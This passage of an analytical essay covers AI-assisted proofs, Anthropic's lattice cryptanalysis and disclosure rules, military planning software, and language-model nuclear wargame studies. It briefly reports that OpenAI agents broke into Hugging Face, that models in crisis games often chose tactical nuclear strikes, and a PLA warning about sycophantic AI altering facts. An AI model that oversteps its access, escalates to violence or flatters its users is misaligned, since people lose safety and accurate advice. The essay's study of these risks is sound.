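The history of Navier–Stokes supports him. Martínez-Zoroa developed his method in a 2021 doctoral thesis, when most people in the field preferred computer simulations. Both AI-assisted teams relied on that method. If a model had settled the question in 2015 with an unreadable proof, Martínez-Zoroa might never have had a reason to develop it.

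Others are more enthusiastic. Michael Douglas of Harvard said the day OpenAI released its manuscripts was the start of "a new era" for mathematics and mathematical physics. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thinks a correct and understood proof of the Riemann hypothesis could serve as "something like a Rosetta Stone" between branches of mathematics, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Many number theorists have also proved results that assume the hypothesis, and these results now hold without that assumption.

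Pasten's hope depends on somebody understanding the proof, which is close to Tao's point. They would disagree mainly about whether people will still work to understand a proof once the problem counts as solved. Alpöge says he intends to do that work. The developers have less reason to pay for it, because their models get most of the credit on the day of the announcement.

### Prestige, customers and security

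The developers seem to have been competing mostly for prestige. OpenAI said it published the Navier–Stokes result to report its models' progress and didn't intend to claim the prize. The result has no immediate practical use, so it seems unlikely that the millions of dollars were spent for the mathematics alone.

Investors were also watching. Alpöge finished his main argument on 15 November and asked Anthropic's chief executive whether he could announce it, because the company was about to go public. He called the timing "horrible" and denied the cynical interpretation. Woit suggested that the hype about physics might help OpenAI's planned share offering. The companies also want mathematicians as users and collaborators. OpenAI gave 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best ChatGPT models. After the October release, the Association for Human Mathematics urged mathematicians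 to stop working with the company.

Security played little visible part in these announcements. No government is known to have changed a military plan because of the Navier–Stokes or Riemann results, and Yau spoke of frontier science, not defence. Security is a greater concern with mathematics that threatens encryption.

Haste clearly led to unreadable papers, missing citations and hundreds of results that nobody had fully checked. It is harder to say whether it also reduced safety effort. Less than two months after other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, the company had 10,000 agents running code on a model it had started training only days earlier, and it switched them to a newer version partway through. OpenAI says it kept its usual monitoring and isolation in place throughout. It gave the agents a stored copy of the internet to read and did not release the model publicly. The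 episode shows how quickly a rumour could lead a company to run a barely tested model on a very large scale, though it isn't evidence that OpenAI skipped a safety test.

A convention for establishing priority could have removed some of the pressure to publish quickly. Scientists used to protect a discovery by leaving a sealed, dated note with an academy until they were ready to publish. A researcher can now do the same by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of a Lean file, which hides the file's contents but can later prove that it existed on that date. Buckmaster and Alpöge had verified their Euler proof in Lean by 22 August. If mathematicians had accepted a fingerprint as securing priority, the two could have taken several more weeks over the papers without losing credit. This convention wouldn't have stopped OpenAI from spending millions because of a rumour, but it would have made waiting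 much less risky for everyone else.

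## The lattice cryptography findings of November 2026

A fast way to solve the problems behind modern encryption could let one government read another's messages, which the Navier–Stokes and Riemann results could not. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers about such problems, based on work by unreleased Claude models. Two days later the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects America's classified networks, told the operators of those networks to replace their encryption faster. The warning seems to have been about a different, unpublished discovery.

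### Why governments are replacing their encryption

Most internet connections begin with public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key even if someone is listening. The older methods depend on problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time. RSA, for example, is secure only if nobody can quickly find the two prime factors of a very large number. A large enough quantum computer, which calculates with the states of quantum particles, could find them quickly. The publicly known machines are too small and fragile, but a spy agency can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later. The NSA says adversaries are already doing this, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

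The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) spent about eight years preparing replacements. FedScoop's *NIST releases three encryption standards to prepare for future quantum attacks* describes the three it issued in August 2024. ML-KEM is for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA is for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. SLH-DSA is a backup for signatures that uses different mathematics. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that by December 2026, ML-KEM protected about 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company. Websites typically pair ML-KEM with an older method, so an attacker has to break both.

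### A secret hidden by small errors

ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on a problem called learning with errors. Suppose someone chooses two secret numbers, *a* = 3 and *b* = 5, and publishes three approximate equations about them. The arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 17.

| Expression | Exact value (secret) | Published value | Error (secret) |
|---|---|---|---|
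| 4*a* + 9*b* | 6 | 7 | +1 |
| 11*a* + 3*b* | 14 | 13 | −1 |
| 5*a* + 2*b* | 8 | 7 | −1 |

If the published values were exact, anyone could find *a* and *b* with school algebra. But treating the first two as exact gives *a* = 14 and *b* = 4, which are far from the true values and make the third expression 10 instead of 7. A computer can still test all 289 possible pairs, and only 3 and 5 come within 1 of every published value. ML-KEM uses at least 512 unknowns and arithmetic modulo 3,329, so nobody can test every possibility.

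The equations also let a stranger send the owner of the secret a private message. The stranger adds some of the equations together, then adds 8, about half of 17, to the right-hand side to send a 1, or leaves it unchanged to send a 0. For example, the last two equations add up to 16*a* + 5*b* ≈ 3, so a 1 is sent as the numbers 16, 5 and 11. The owner calculates 16 × 3 + 5 × 5 = 73, which is 5 modulo 17, and subtracts that 5 from 11. The result, 6, is closer to 8 than to 0, so the message was a 1.

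A lattice is a regular grid of points, and those used in cryptography have hundreds of dimensions. In the example, the exact values for every possible secret, together with all the points that differ from them by multiples of 17, form a three-dimensional lattice. The published values (7, 13, 7) are close to the lattice point (6, 14, 8). Recovering the secret therefore means finding the nearest lattice point, which is easy in three dimensions but, as far as anyone knows, extremely hard in several hundred.

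A system of 512 equations in 512 unknowns has 262,144 coefficients, and if they are unrelated, all of them must be stored. ML-KEM stores fewer because its coefficients follow a pattern. Within a block, each row is the previous row shifted one place to the right, with the last number moved to the front and its sign changed, so (2, 7, 1, 5) is followed by (−5, 2, 7, 1). One row of *n* numbers therefore determines an *n*-by-*n* block. The smallest version of ML-KEM uses four blocks with *n* = 256, arranged two by two, so it needs only 1,024 numbers. Mathematicians call the result a module lattice and the number of blocks along each side its rank, *k*.

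The pattern makes keys smaller and calculations faster. Even so, setting up a key with the middle version of ML-KEM takes 2,272 bytes of communication, compared with 64 for a modern elliptic-curve method, according to *Prepping for post-quantum* (Patton and Schwabe, 2025). Unstructured lattices, which lack the pattern, require even more. NIST's choice of structured lattices was a trade-off, because any pattern that helps honest users may also help an attacker.

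### What Anthropic published

The most important of the four papers presents a quantum algorithm for some module-lattice problems, including some versions of learning with errors. The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, which lies between polynomial time (generally considered fast) and exponential time (generally considered impractically slow).

Suppose three algorithms each take 2⁶⁴ steps when *n* = 256. Doubling *n* raises the number of steps to 2⁷² for an algorithm that takes *n*⁸ steps (polynomial), to 2⁸¹ for one that takes *n* to the power log₂ *n* (quasi-polynomial), and to 2¹²⁸ for one that takes 2 to the power *n*/4 (exponential). For a fixed rank *k*, Anthropic's algorithm is quasi-polynomial, and the best earlier attacks were roughly exponential.

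The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry, examined the results before publication. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) says that Anthropic reported no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured ones. Other results in the release strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices. According to Anews' *Anthropics AI finds weak spot in future encryption* (2026), Anthropic wrote that its findings "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices" but still called ML-KEM and ML-DSA two of the strongest public-key algorithms available.

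Researchers had already been working towards such an attack. *A quasi-polynomial time quantum algorithm for the extrapolated dihedral coset problem* (Bai, Jangir and colleagues, 2025) solves a related problem at a similar speed. The algorithm needs more data than learning with errors supplies and works only for moduli that are powers of two, so it doesn't apply to ML-KEM. CIRG also mentions attacks that run on ordinary computers and use OpenAI's October disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but these are only slightly faster than exponential.

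Anthropic released Lean versions of its proofs. Martin reports that when the papers came out, no human mathematician had independently checked the proofs, and only AI models had compared the Lean statements with the papers. There could therefore be a mismatch like the one in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes code.

### Why a faster algorithm can leave real systems safe

An asymptotic advance makes the number of steps grow more slowly as the problem gets larger, but it may not reduce that number at any size people use. The table shows this with made-up constants. The old attack takes 2 to the power *n*/2 steps, and the new one takes *n* to the power 16 log₂ *n*.

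| *n* | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹⁰²⁴ |
| 1,024 | 2⁵¹² | 2¹⁶⁰⁰ |
| 4,096 | 2²⁰⁴⁸ | 2²³⁰⁴ |
| 8,192 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 2²⁷⁰⁴ |

The new attack is better than the one it was meant to improve on only when *n* is above 4,096, where neither attack is possible. At *n* = 256, the new attack is far worse.

The actual standards are in a similar position. CIRG estimates that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, against even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The group used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate how many operations it would need, and made assumptions favourable to the attacker. ML-KEM and ML-DSA also keep *n* at 256 and gain strength by increasing *k*, whereas Anthropic's speedup applies as *n* grows. A larger *k* makes the attack require more computation.

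CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but the exponent would have to fall from more than 1,000 to well below 100 before anyone could hope to run it. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, a CIRG member, says the gap between the theoretical result and a practical attack is still very large, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*. Keegan Ryan of the security firm Trail of Bits says the findings are hard to verify because the quantum computers they require don't exist, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*.

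### The HAWK attack in July

Anthropic had published a more damaging attack four months earlier. It targeted HAWK, a proposed signature scheme and the only lattice-based one among nine candidates in the third round of NIST's contest for additional standards. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already shown that a certain kind of symmetry would let an attacker recover a HAWK key by searching a lattice of roughly half the original dimension. They didn't know of a symmetry that would work, but Claude Mythos Preview found one, according to The Hacker News (2026).

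If the number of steps in an attack grows exponentially with the dimension, halving the dimension halves the exponent, so an attack that took 2¹²⁸ steps would take about 2⁶⁴. HAWK's designers withdrew it from the contest, as *From HAWK Withdrawal to 7-Round AES* (2026) recounts. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) also announced a better attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data once both sides share a key. Neither result affected a system in use.

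Wetmore (2026), in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, argues that the contest worked as intended because it exposed the flaw before anyone depended on the scheme. He works for Entrust, which sells security products, but the point is sound. Discovering the flaw five years after adoption would have forced every user to replace HAWK, and a government that found it first could have forged signatures in the meantime.

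### Two weeks of rumours

*Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic shared drafts of the November papers with independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November. The public heard only rumours. On 24 November Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing researcher at the University of Texas, wrote on his blog that he had heard many reports that a laboratory had a fast factoring method, which would break RSA. He didn't know how much to believe them and later struck the comment out. On 28 November an app developer claimed that a laboratory had cracked RSA, and Elon Musk replied that he had heard the same from several people. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* traces these posts.

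Aaronson wrote on 27 November that a major theoretical result was coming but wouldn't endanger deployed systems. Speculation continued. Two days later, according to The Tech Portal, Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, posted a link to CIRG's website without explanation and then had to say that he wasn't announcing anything.

Hours before the papers appeared, two Democratic members of Congress, James Walkinshaw and Bennie Thompson, asked the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee to arrange a classified briefing. They wanted Anthropic, OpenAI and three government bodies to address whether advanced models could break encryption and what agencies needed to protect their networks, MeriTalk reports.

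Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the laboratories' silence "a clown show". In ACS's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?*, Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne also criticised Anthropic for letting speculation build. The criticism is fair. Two weeks gave rumours time to spread before mathematicians could check the proofs. Anthropic could have announced at the start that its result didn't concern RSA or threaten any system in use, without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

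### The discovery that nobody has published

On 2 December the NSA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House's cyber office said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the statement denied any immediate and widespread threat. The NSA separately urged operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to resist quantum computers.

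AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, a news digest, cites a Washington Post report that the warnings concern an unpublished AI discovery, but labels the item a rumour. A Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times ran as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, supports the claim better. A US official told the Journal the warning concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic had just published, but wouldn't name the companies involved. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that evening: "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal." He said he couldn't yet give all the details, according to The Straits Times' *‘Do not ignore this’: Tech giants urge encryption overhaul after AI warning*.

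An undisclosed discovery therefore very probably exists, but nobody outside a small circle can judge its importance. The official advice to move quickly to ML-KEM would make little sense if the new weakness were in ML-KEM, so it is more likely to affect RSA, elliptic curves or another older method. Foreign codebreakers can draw the same conclusion from the warning, even though it gives no details.

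Anthropic's published attack is no reason to delay the move either. Daniele Micciancio of the University of California San Diego, a member of CIRG, told Fortune that stopping would leave companies using methods such as RSA, which take far fewer quantum resources to break. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline* cites an estimate that a quantum computer with about 10,000 qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, could break a common elliptic-curve system. CIRG recommends continuing the transition at the highest security level each application can support, combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, and designing systems so that operators can replace one scheme quickly.

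### Arms race or shared repair

A state that alone knows how to break a common encryption system can read its rivals' messages for as long as they keep using it, but would lose that advantage by telling anyone. The security researcher Schneier (2017) wrote in *NSA Brute-Force Keysearch Machine* that breaking other nations' cryptography is "squarely in the NSA's mission". The agency also has to protect American systems, many of which use the same mathematics as everyone else's, so keeping a weakness secret leaves American banks and hospitals exposed too.

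Keeping a weakness secret helps only while nobody else finds it. The US government wants its most important systems to have post-quantum protection for key agreement by the end of 2030, about four years after the NSA's warning. If rivals have a 5% chance of finding a given weakness each year, the secret has an 81% chance of lasting those four years. If they have a 50% chance each year, the secret has a 6% chance of lasting. AI probably moves the yearly chance towards the higher figure, because several developers are giving the same famous problems to similar models. In September, OpenAI's agents and the team of Alpöge and Buckmaster produced related results on the Euler equations within weeks of each other. Secrets can also leak, and AI developers have less experience guarding them than intelligence agencies do.

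The public reaction looked much more like repair than an arms race. Anthropic published its results, and the NSA issued its warning publicly, so Chinese and Russian officials could read it too. Sabin and Olson (2026) report in *Do not ignore this. Do not underestimate it* that eight technology companies, including the rivals OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, jointly urged everyone to upgrade. Much of this work was already planned, but the discoveries made it more urgent. A rule requiring quantum-resistant encryption in new equipment for national security systems was due to take effect on 1 January 2027, and Cloudflare had moved its own target to 2029.

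There is no public evidence that any government expanded its codebreaking because of the findings. This is only weak evidence that none did, because a government that did so would keep it secret. The NSA has details of the unpublished discovery that other countries lack, and it could use them against foreign systems while it repairs American ones. A state can also race to decrypt messages it has already collected, which no upgrade will protect, even while it helps everyone secure new ones.

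### A rule that favours repair

Software companies that find a flaw in another company's program often give it about 90 days to fix the flaw before publishing it. That doesn't work well for mathematics, because replacing an encryption standard takes years, and keeping an attack secret that long makes it more likely that someone will rediscover or steal it. Publishing everything immediately is also dangerous if the attack is practical and people have had no time to upgrade.

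A better rule would separate the public warning from the publication of the method. A developer that found a weakness would immediately tell the body responsible for the standard, the government and an independent panel. The panel matters because a government with codebreakers has a reason to delay publication. Anthropic's drafts reached outside cryptographers and the US government on the same day, so neither could have suppressed the result alone. Within days, the panel would announce which systems the weakness affected and how urgently people should replace them. The method would follow on a fixed date that only the panel could postpone.

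The public would still have to trust the panel's judgment, but might not have to take its word that the method exists. When Google improved the quantum attack on elliptic curves, it withheld the algorithm and released a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a claim is true without revealing the method behind it. Such a proof would have been useful in late November, when nobody could tell real discoveries from rumours.

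Full publication is still eventually necessary because outsiders find mistakes. In April 2024 a researcher claimed a fast quantum attack on lattice cryptography, and others soon found a flaw, as p51lee recounts in a short guide. In August 2026 Daniel Simon claimed a fast quantum algorithm for a closely related problem. Three researchers then proved that the algorithm couldn't work and that no repair to his analysis would fix it, according to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026). If a government had kept either claim secret, its officials might have spent years acting on it.

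CIRG also asks developers to report which systems resisted their models and how much effort they spent on each. A failed attack by a strong model is some evidence that a scheme is sound, and a standards body could use that evidence when choosing the next scheme. But developers have little commercial reason to announce failures, so a rule would probably have to require these reports.

The delay before publishing a weakness should depend on whether a replacement is ready. One exists for RSA and elliptic curves, so people who are warned early can switch to it. A practical break of ML-KEM would be harder to handle. NIST has chosen a backup called HQC, which is based on different mathematics, but most systems don't yet use it. CIRG wants NIST to standardise more such alternatives, even if they are less efficient. No disclosure rule can bind a foreign intelligence service, but a tested replacement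 protects against a weakness no matter who finds it first.

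## Planning software in military command

After reading an enemy's messages, a military staff still has to work out how to respond. American and Chinese forces are buying AI for that work too. If the software lets one side decide faster, the other may feel it has to take people out of its own decisions to keep up, which would be a military version of cutting safety effort.

### What planning software does

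A military staff turns a commander's goal into a plan by drafting several alternatives, called courses of action, working out how the enemy might respond to each, assigning ships, aircraft and supplies, and recommending one. Software can help at every step. A language model can draft the courses of action, a simulation can play each one out many times, an optimisation program can allocate the forces, and a scoring rule can rank the results.

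Suppose ten trucks have to take supplies to a garrison, and the software has drafted three courses of action:

- **Coast road.** The trip takes one day. All ten trucks arrive if the road is clear, but only four if the enemy has laid an ambush.
- **Mountain road.** The trip takes three days. The enemy can't reach the road, but two trucks break down.
- **Strike first.** Aircraft bomb the suspected ambush site and the convoy then takes the coast road. Nine trucks arrive within two days.

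If the probability of an ambush is *p*, an average of 10 − 6*p* trucks arrive by the coast road. The table shows the scores as the staff changes one setting at a time, with the software's recommendation in bold.

| Setting | Coast road | Mountain road | Strike first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count trucks only, *p* = 0.2 | 8.8 | 8 | **9** |
| Also deduct 3 points for opening fire | **8.8** | 8 | 6 |
| Also raise *p* to 0.7 | 5.8 | **8** | 6 |
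| Also require arrival within two days | 5.8 | 0 | **6** |

The recommendation changes each time the inputs do. When the objective counts only trucks, the software recommends bombing for an average gain of a fifth of a truck, because the objective leaves out the risk of starting a war. The 3-point deduction accounts for that risk, but somebody had to choose the number. The value of *p*, which models the enemy, determines which of the two roads the software recommends. The time limit then rules out the safe road, and the software recommends the strike again, although nothing else has changed. An officer who saw only the final ranking wouldn't know that one more day would have made the strike unnecessary.

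The rules of Go defined the legal moves and final score for AlphaGo's search, but a military staff must estimate or choose nearly every number in such a table.

### What armed forces have bought and tested

The best-known American project is Thunderforge. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, gave the company Scale AI a prototype contract. According to DefenseScoop (2025), the system combines Scale AI's agents with software from Anduril and language models from Microsoft, and was to go first to the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. IEEE Spectrum's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames* explains that several agents criticise a war plan from different angles to find weaknesses the human planners missed. The Indo-Pacific Command tried parts of the system in a tabletop exercise in June 2025.

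Progress since then is hard to judge. In January 2026 Scale AI's own blog still used the future tense for the most ambitious part, agents that "will be designed to" run thousands of simulations overnight. In October Newsroom America, summarising a Breaking Defense article, reported that planning teams using AI agents had completed mission analysis 36% faster in independent tests. Mission analysis is the early step in which a staff works out what its orders require, so finishing it sooner doesn't mean that the plan is better.

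Collins (2026) reports in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* that, in Air Force experiments in 2025, two companies' systems produced more than 6,000 solutions to 20 battlefield problems in an hour and ranked them by the commander's intent. Staff could not weigh the roughly 300 solutions per problem in the time available, so they would depend on the ranking, and therefore on the settings that determine it.

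US Space Command came closer to real planning in November 2025, when more than 70 leaders used three AI tools to help prepare its campaign order for 2026. Oxford (2026) reports in *US Space Command APEX summit explores AI for campaign planning* that staff members checked the output, a process one of them called "AI generated, human curated".

The evidence of wartime use concerns narrower jobs. *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) reports that during the 2026 war with Iran, technical experts sat beside the staff of US Transportation Command, which moves American troops and equipment, and built dozens of prototype apps. SOFREP's *Pentagon Bets $15B on Artificial Intelligence to Outthink Adversaries* claims, without giving a source, that the Maven system processed 1,000 targets on the first day of strikes. Even if that is true, choosing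 targets is a different task from planning a campaign. Neither report shows that an armed force has fought a campaign on a plan that software chose.

Much of what outsiders know about Chinese projects comes from purchasing records. Researchers at Georgetown University's CSET reviewed thousands of requests from the People's Liberation Army (PLA) over three years. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* summarises their findings, which include decision aids meant to anticipate an adversary's movements and systems that simulate battlefields. According to ChinaTechNews' *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), a report by two committees of the US House of Representatives cites records in which the military sought servers to run DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen for a command system. The committees' chairmen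 want tighter restrictions on Chinese models, so they have an interest in the finding. A request for servers also shows only what the military wanted to buy.

In one Chinese demonstration with published figures, the National University of Defence Technology tested an aid for battalion commanders against five officers with an average of 12 years' service in a simulated beach landing. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială militară a Chinei i-a depășit pe comandanții umani*, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that the aid made the decision cycle 43% faster and recalled key information with over 90% accuracy under heavy jamming. Five officers are a very small comparison group, and the developers ran the test themselves. The aid also has little to work from for a new commander with no recorded decisions, and its developers trained it only for landings.

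American planners cite China as a reason for adopting this software, but the CSET researchers also found a domestic motive in China. Its leaders don't trust their own chain of command and want software to make up for its lack of combat experience. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, connects this motive to Xi Jinping's purges. By January 2026, Xi had removed five of the six members he had appointed in 2022 to the commission that runs the armed forces. A leader with so few experienced generals would want decision aids even if the United States had none.

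### The pressure to decide faster

In *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, a post on Scale AI's blog, Tadross and Jonker (2026) argue for faster military planning. They say American war plans take two years to write and are often obsolete by the time they are printed. They compare a force with AI agents to a chess player who makes three moves for each of the opponent's.

They also describe the human role as moving from "in the loop", where a person has to approve an action before it happens, to "on the loop", where a person watches and can step in but the software acts without waiting for approval. Scale AI sells such systems, so it has a reason to exaggerate the danger of being slow.

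The same comparison raises a worry about safety. Suppose one side's software responds to an attack in a minute, while the other side's officers take ten minutes to approve each response. By then the situation may have changed, so the slower side has a reason to stop requiring approval. Once it does, the faster side loses its advantage and has more reason to loosen its remaining checks.

People can lose control of military decisions to software without anyone ordering it. The Cipher Brief raises the case of a commander who ignores the AI and then loses. If the army punishes that commander, others will learn to follow the software blindly. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions must stay in human hands.

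However, faster planning often does little to speed up an army. Suppose a brigade takes 12 hours to find the enemy, 10 hours to plan, 1 hour to get the commander's approval and 49 hours to move, 72 hours in all. If all the planning took 36% less time, the brigade would save 3.6 hours, or 5% of the total. Dropping the commander's approval would save about 1%. Giving up that check for so little would be reckless, and a rival that did so would gain hardly any advantage.

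Some of the tools fit this pattern. The Chinese battalion aid focuses on what the commander doesn't know. In the simulated landing, it flagged that the enemy's reserves were unaccounted for and recommended sending scouts. The apps built during the Iran war were for a command that handles only transport. Better software can shorten transport delays too, but it can't make a ship sail much faster.

The calculation is very different for missile defence, drone swarms or attacks on computer networks. If a missile is two minutes away, an approval that takes one minute uses half the available time. The speed argument is therefore strong for fast weapons but weak for campaign planning, which is Thunderforge's main purpose. Targeting falls somewhere in between, and developers are working to speed it up. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026)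 describes one such project.

### Language models in crisis wargames

The danger of removing the human check depends on what the software would do without it. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises early experiments from 2024 in which most language models escalated in wargames between invented countries, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.

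In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate version with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 games. Each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and an action, which didn't have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to simulate an accident.

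Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of simulated accidents, after choosing actions that were already extreme. None of the models chose any of the eight concessions on the menu.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. This resembles the convoy example, in which a time limit removed the patient option. The difference may not be due to the deadlines alone, because the games with deadlines also had different storylines, as Payne acknowledges, and each model played only a handful of games of each kind.

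In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) expected similar results from their own game about a border dispute, but the models found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear attacks began only when League and Dawson gave that side the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms. They suspect that escalation comes more from a game's objectives than from the models. But they ran each version only a few times, and their players could write any move instead of choosing from a menu, so they can't say which difference from Payne's game mattered.

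Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested nine models on a single move. Each advised a nuclear-armed country that was expected to win, against an opponent that could not retaliate, so launching always guaranteed victory. The instructions mentioned no civilians. In English, GPT-5.2 launched every time, even when its side was already winning comfortably. Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90% of runs when it was losing and never when it was level or ahead. Instructing Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reason in Japanese instead of English lowered its launch rate in the winning position from 93% to 37%. An adviser whose answer on nuclear war depends that much on the language it reasons in should be supervised.

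Jensen and colleagues asked eight models for advice without telling them to win. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and each model answered every version five times. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8% to 23%, but every model recommended actual use less than 2% of the time. When asked the same question again, models switched between nuclear and non-nuclear options in 24% of cases. They chose nuclear options 31% of the time when the acting country was North Korea and 10% when it was the United States. The study has no human answers for comparison. Four of its seven authors work for Scale AI, Thunderforge's contractor, although the results do little to promote the company's product.

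All three of these larger studies tested GPT-5.2. It used nuclear weapons in most of Payne's games and in every one of Touchent's English runs, but in under 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. The percentages measure different things, since a game contains many moves and a scenario only one, but a gap that wide must come largely from the set-up. A test of the model alone is therefore a poor guide to how a planning tool built on it will behave, because whoever configures the tool sets the objective and the time limit. The models in all three studies are older than GPT-6 Astra, so the exact rates may be out of date.

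The results weaken the case for removing the human check. If unchecked software reliably won battles, each side would gain by trusting it whatever the other did, as in a prisoner's dilemma. But software that might start a nuclear war because of a badly chosen deadline gives each side a self-interested reason to keep people involved.

### Two understandings on human control

In November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have now said something similar. Leaders give up little by promising this, because few would want a machine to make that decision anyway. The promise also covers only the decision itself, so AI can still supply the warning of an attack, the estimate of the enemy's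 intentions and the list of responses that a president sees.

Presidents Trump and Xi went further, by the American account, when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI. VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement.

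Bessent described the agreement's scope in two ways. His phrase "any military decisions" would cover a drone picking out a single vehicle. But he also said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", which would probably exclude the drone. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained what counts as major, how much human participation is enough or how anyone would monitor compliance.

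Neither side has promised to slow down. Bessent said the agreement had nothing to do with competition, and Trump told reporters the same day that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). Seven weeks earlier the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones.

### When is a human involved?

A person can be in the loop and still have almost no control. Maven is said to have processed 1,000 targets in a day. One officer approving all of them, working 24 hours without a break, would have had about 86 seconds for each, which is too little time to find a mistake. Ten officers dividing the targets among themselves would have had over 14 minutes for each, which is enough.

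More time doesn't help if the officer can't see what the software left out. In the convoy example, the choice that mattered was the two-day limit, which someone typed in before the final ranking. Human involvement would have to cover the objective and the assumptions as well as the final approval.

The software can also undermine the person's judgment. *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that the PLA's official newspaper warned in June 2026 that AI models might alter the facts to suit their users' biases. If the software agrees with a commander's every hunch, it no longer helps correct the commander's mistakes, even though the commander is still formally in charge.

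Compliance with even a precise definition would be difficult to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot see from outside whether software is set to wait for human approval, and a technician can switch that setting off in minutes. Logs of human approvals would help only if the other side could be sure they were complete. They would also reveal how a country makes decisions in war, which it would be very reluctant to show a rival.

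Public doctrine is easier to observe, and China's favours human command. In the PLA's newspaper, Lim counted 45 articles in 2018 and 153 in 2025 that gave the human commander final authority over operations involving AI. He treats them as evidence of the PLA's public commitments, not of what it believes or would do in a war.

Neither government can verify that the other is keeping these promises, so each will keep them only where it would want a human check anyway. That probably includes nuclear launch and most campaign planning, where the check takes little time. Governments are least likely to keep the promises for fast weapons, where dropping the check might decide a battle and the other side would find out only afterwards, if at all.

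## Safety commitments that depend on what rivals do

AI developers publish some of their rules for AI, while armed forces keep most of theirs secret. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish policies for testing their models for severe risks and limiting those risks. Four more joined later, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that have published one. These policies offer evidence about racing because companies usually explain why they loosen them, and several have written in advance that a rival's conduct could be a reason to do so.

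### The promise to pause

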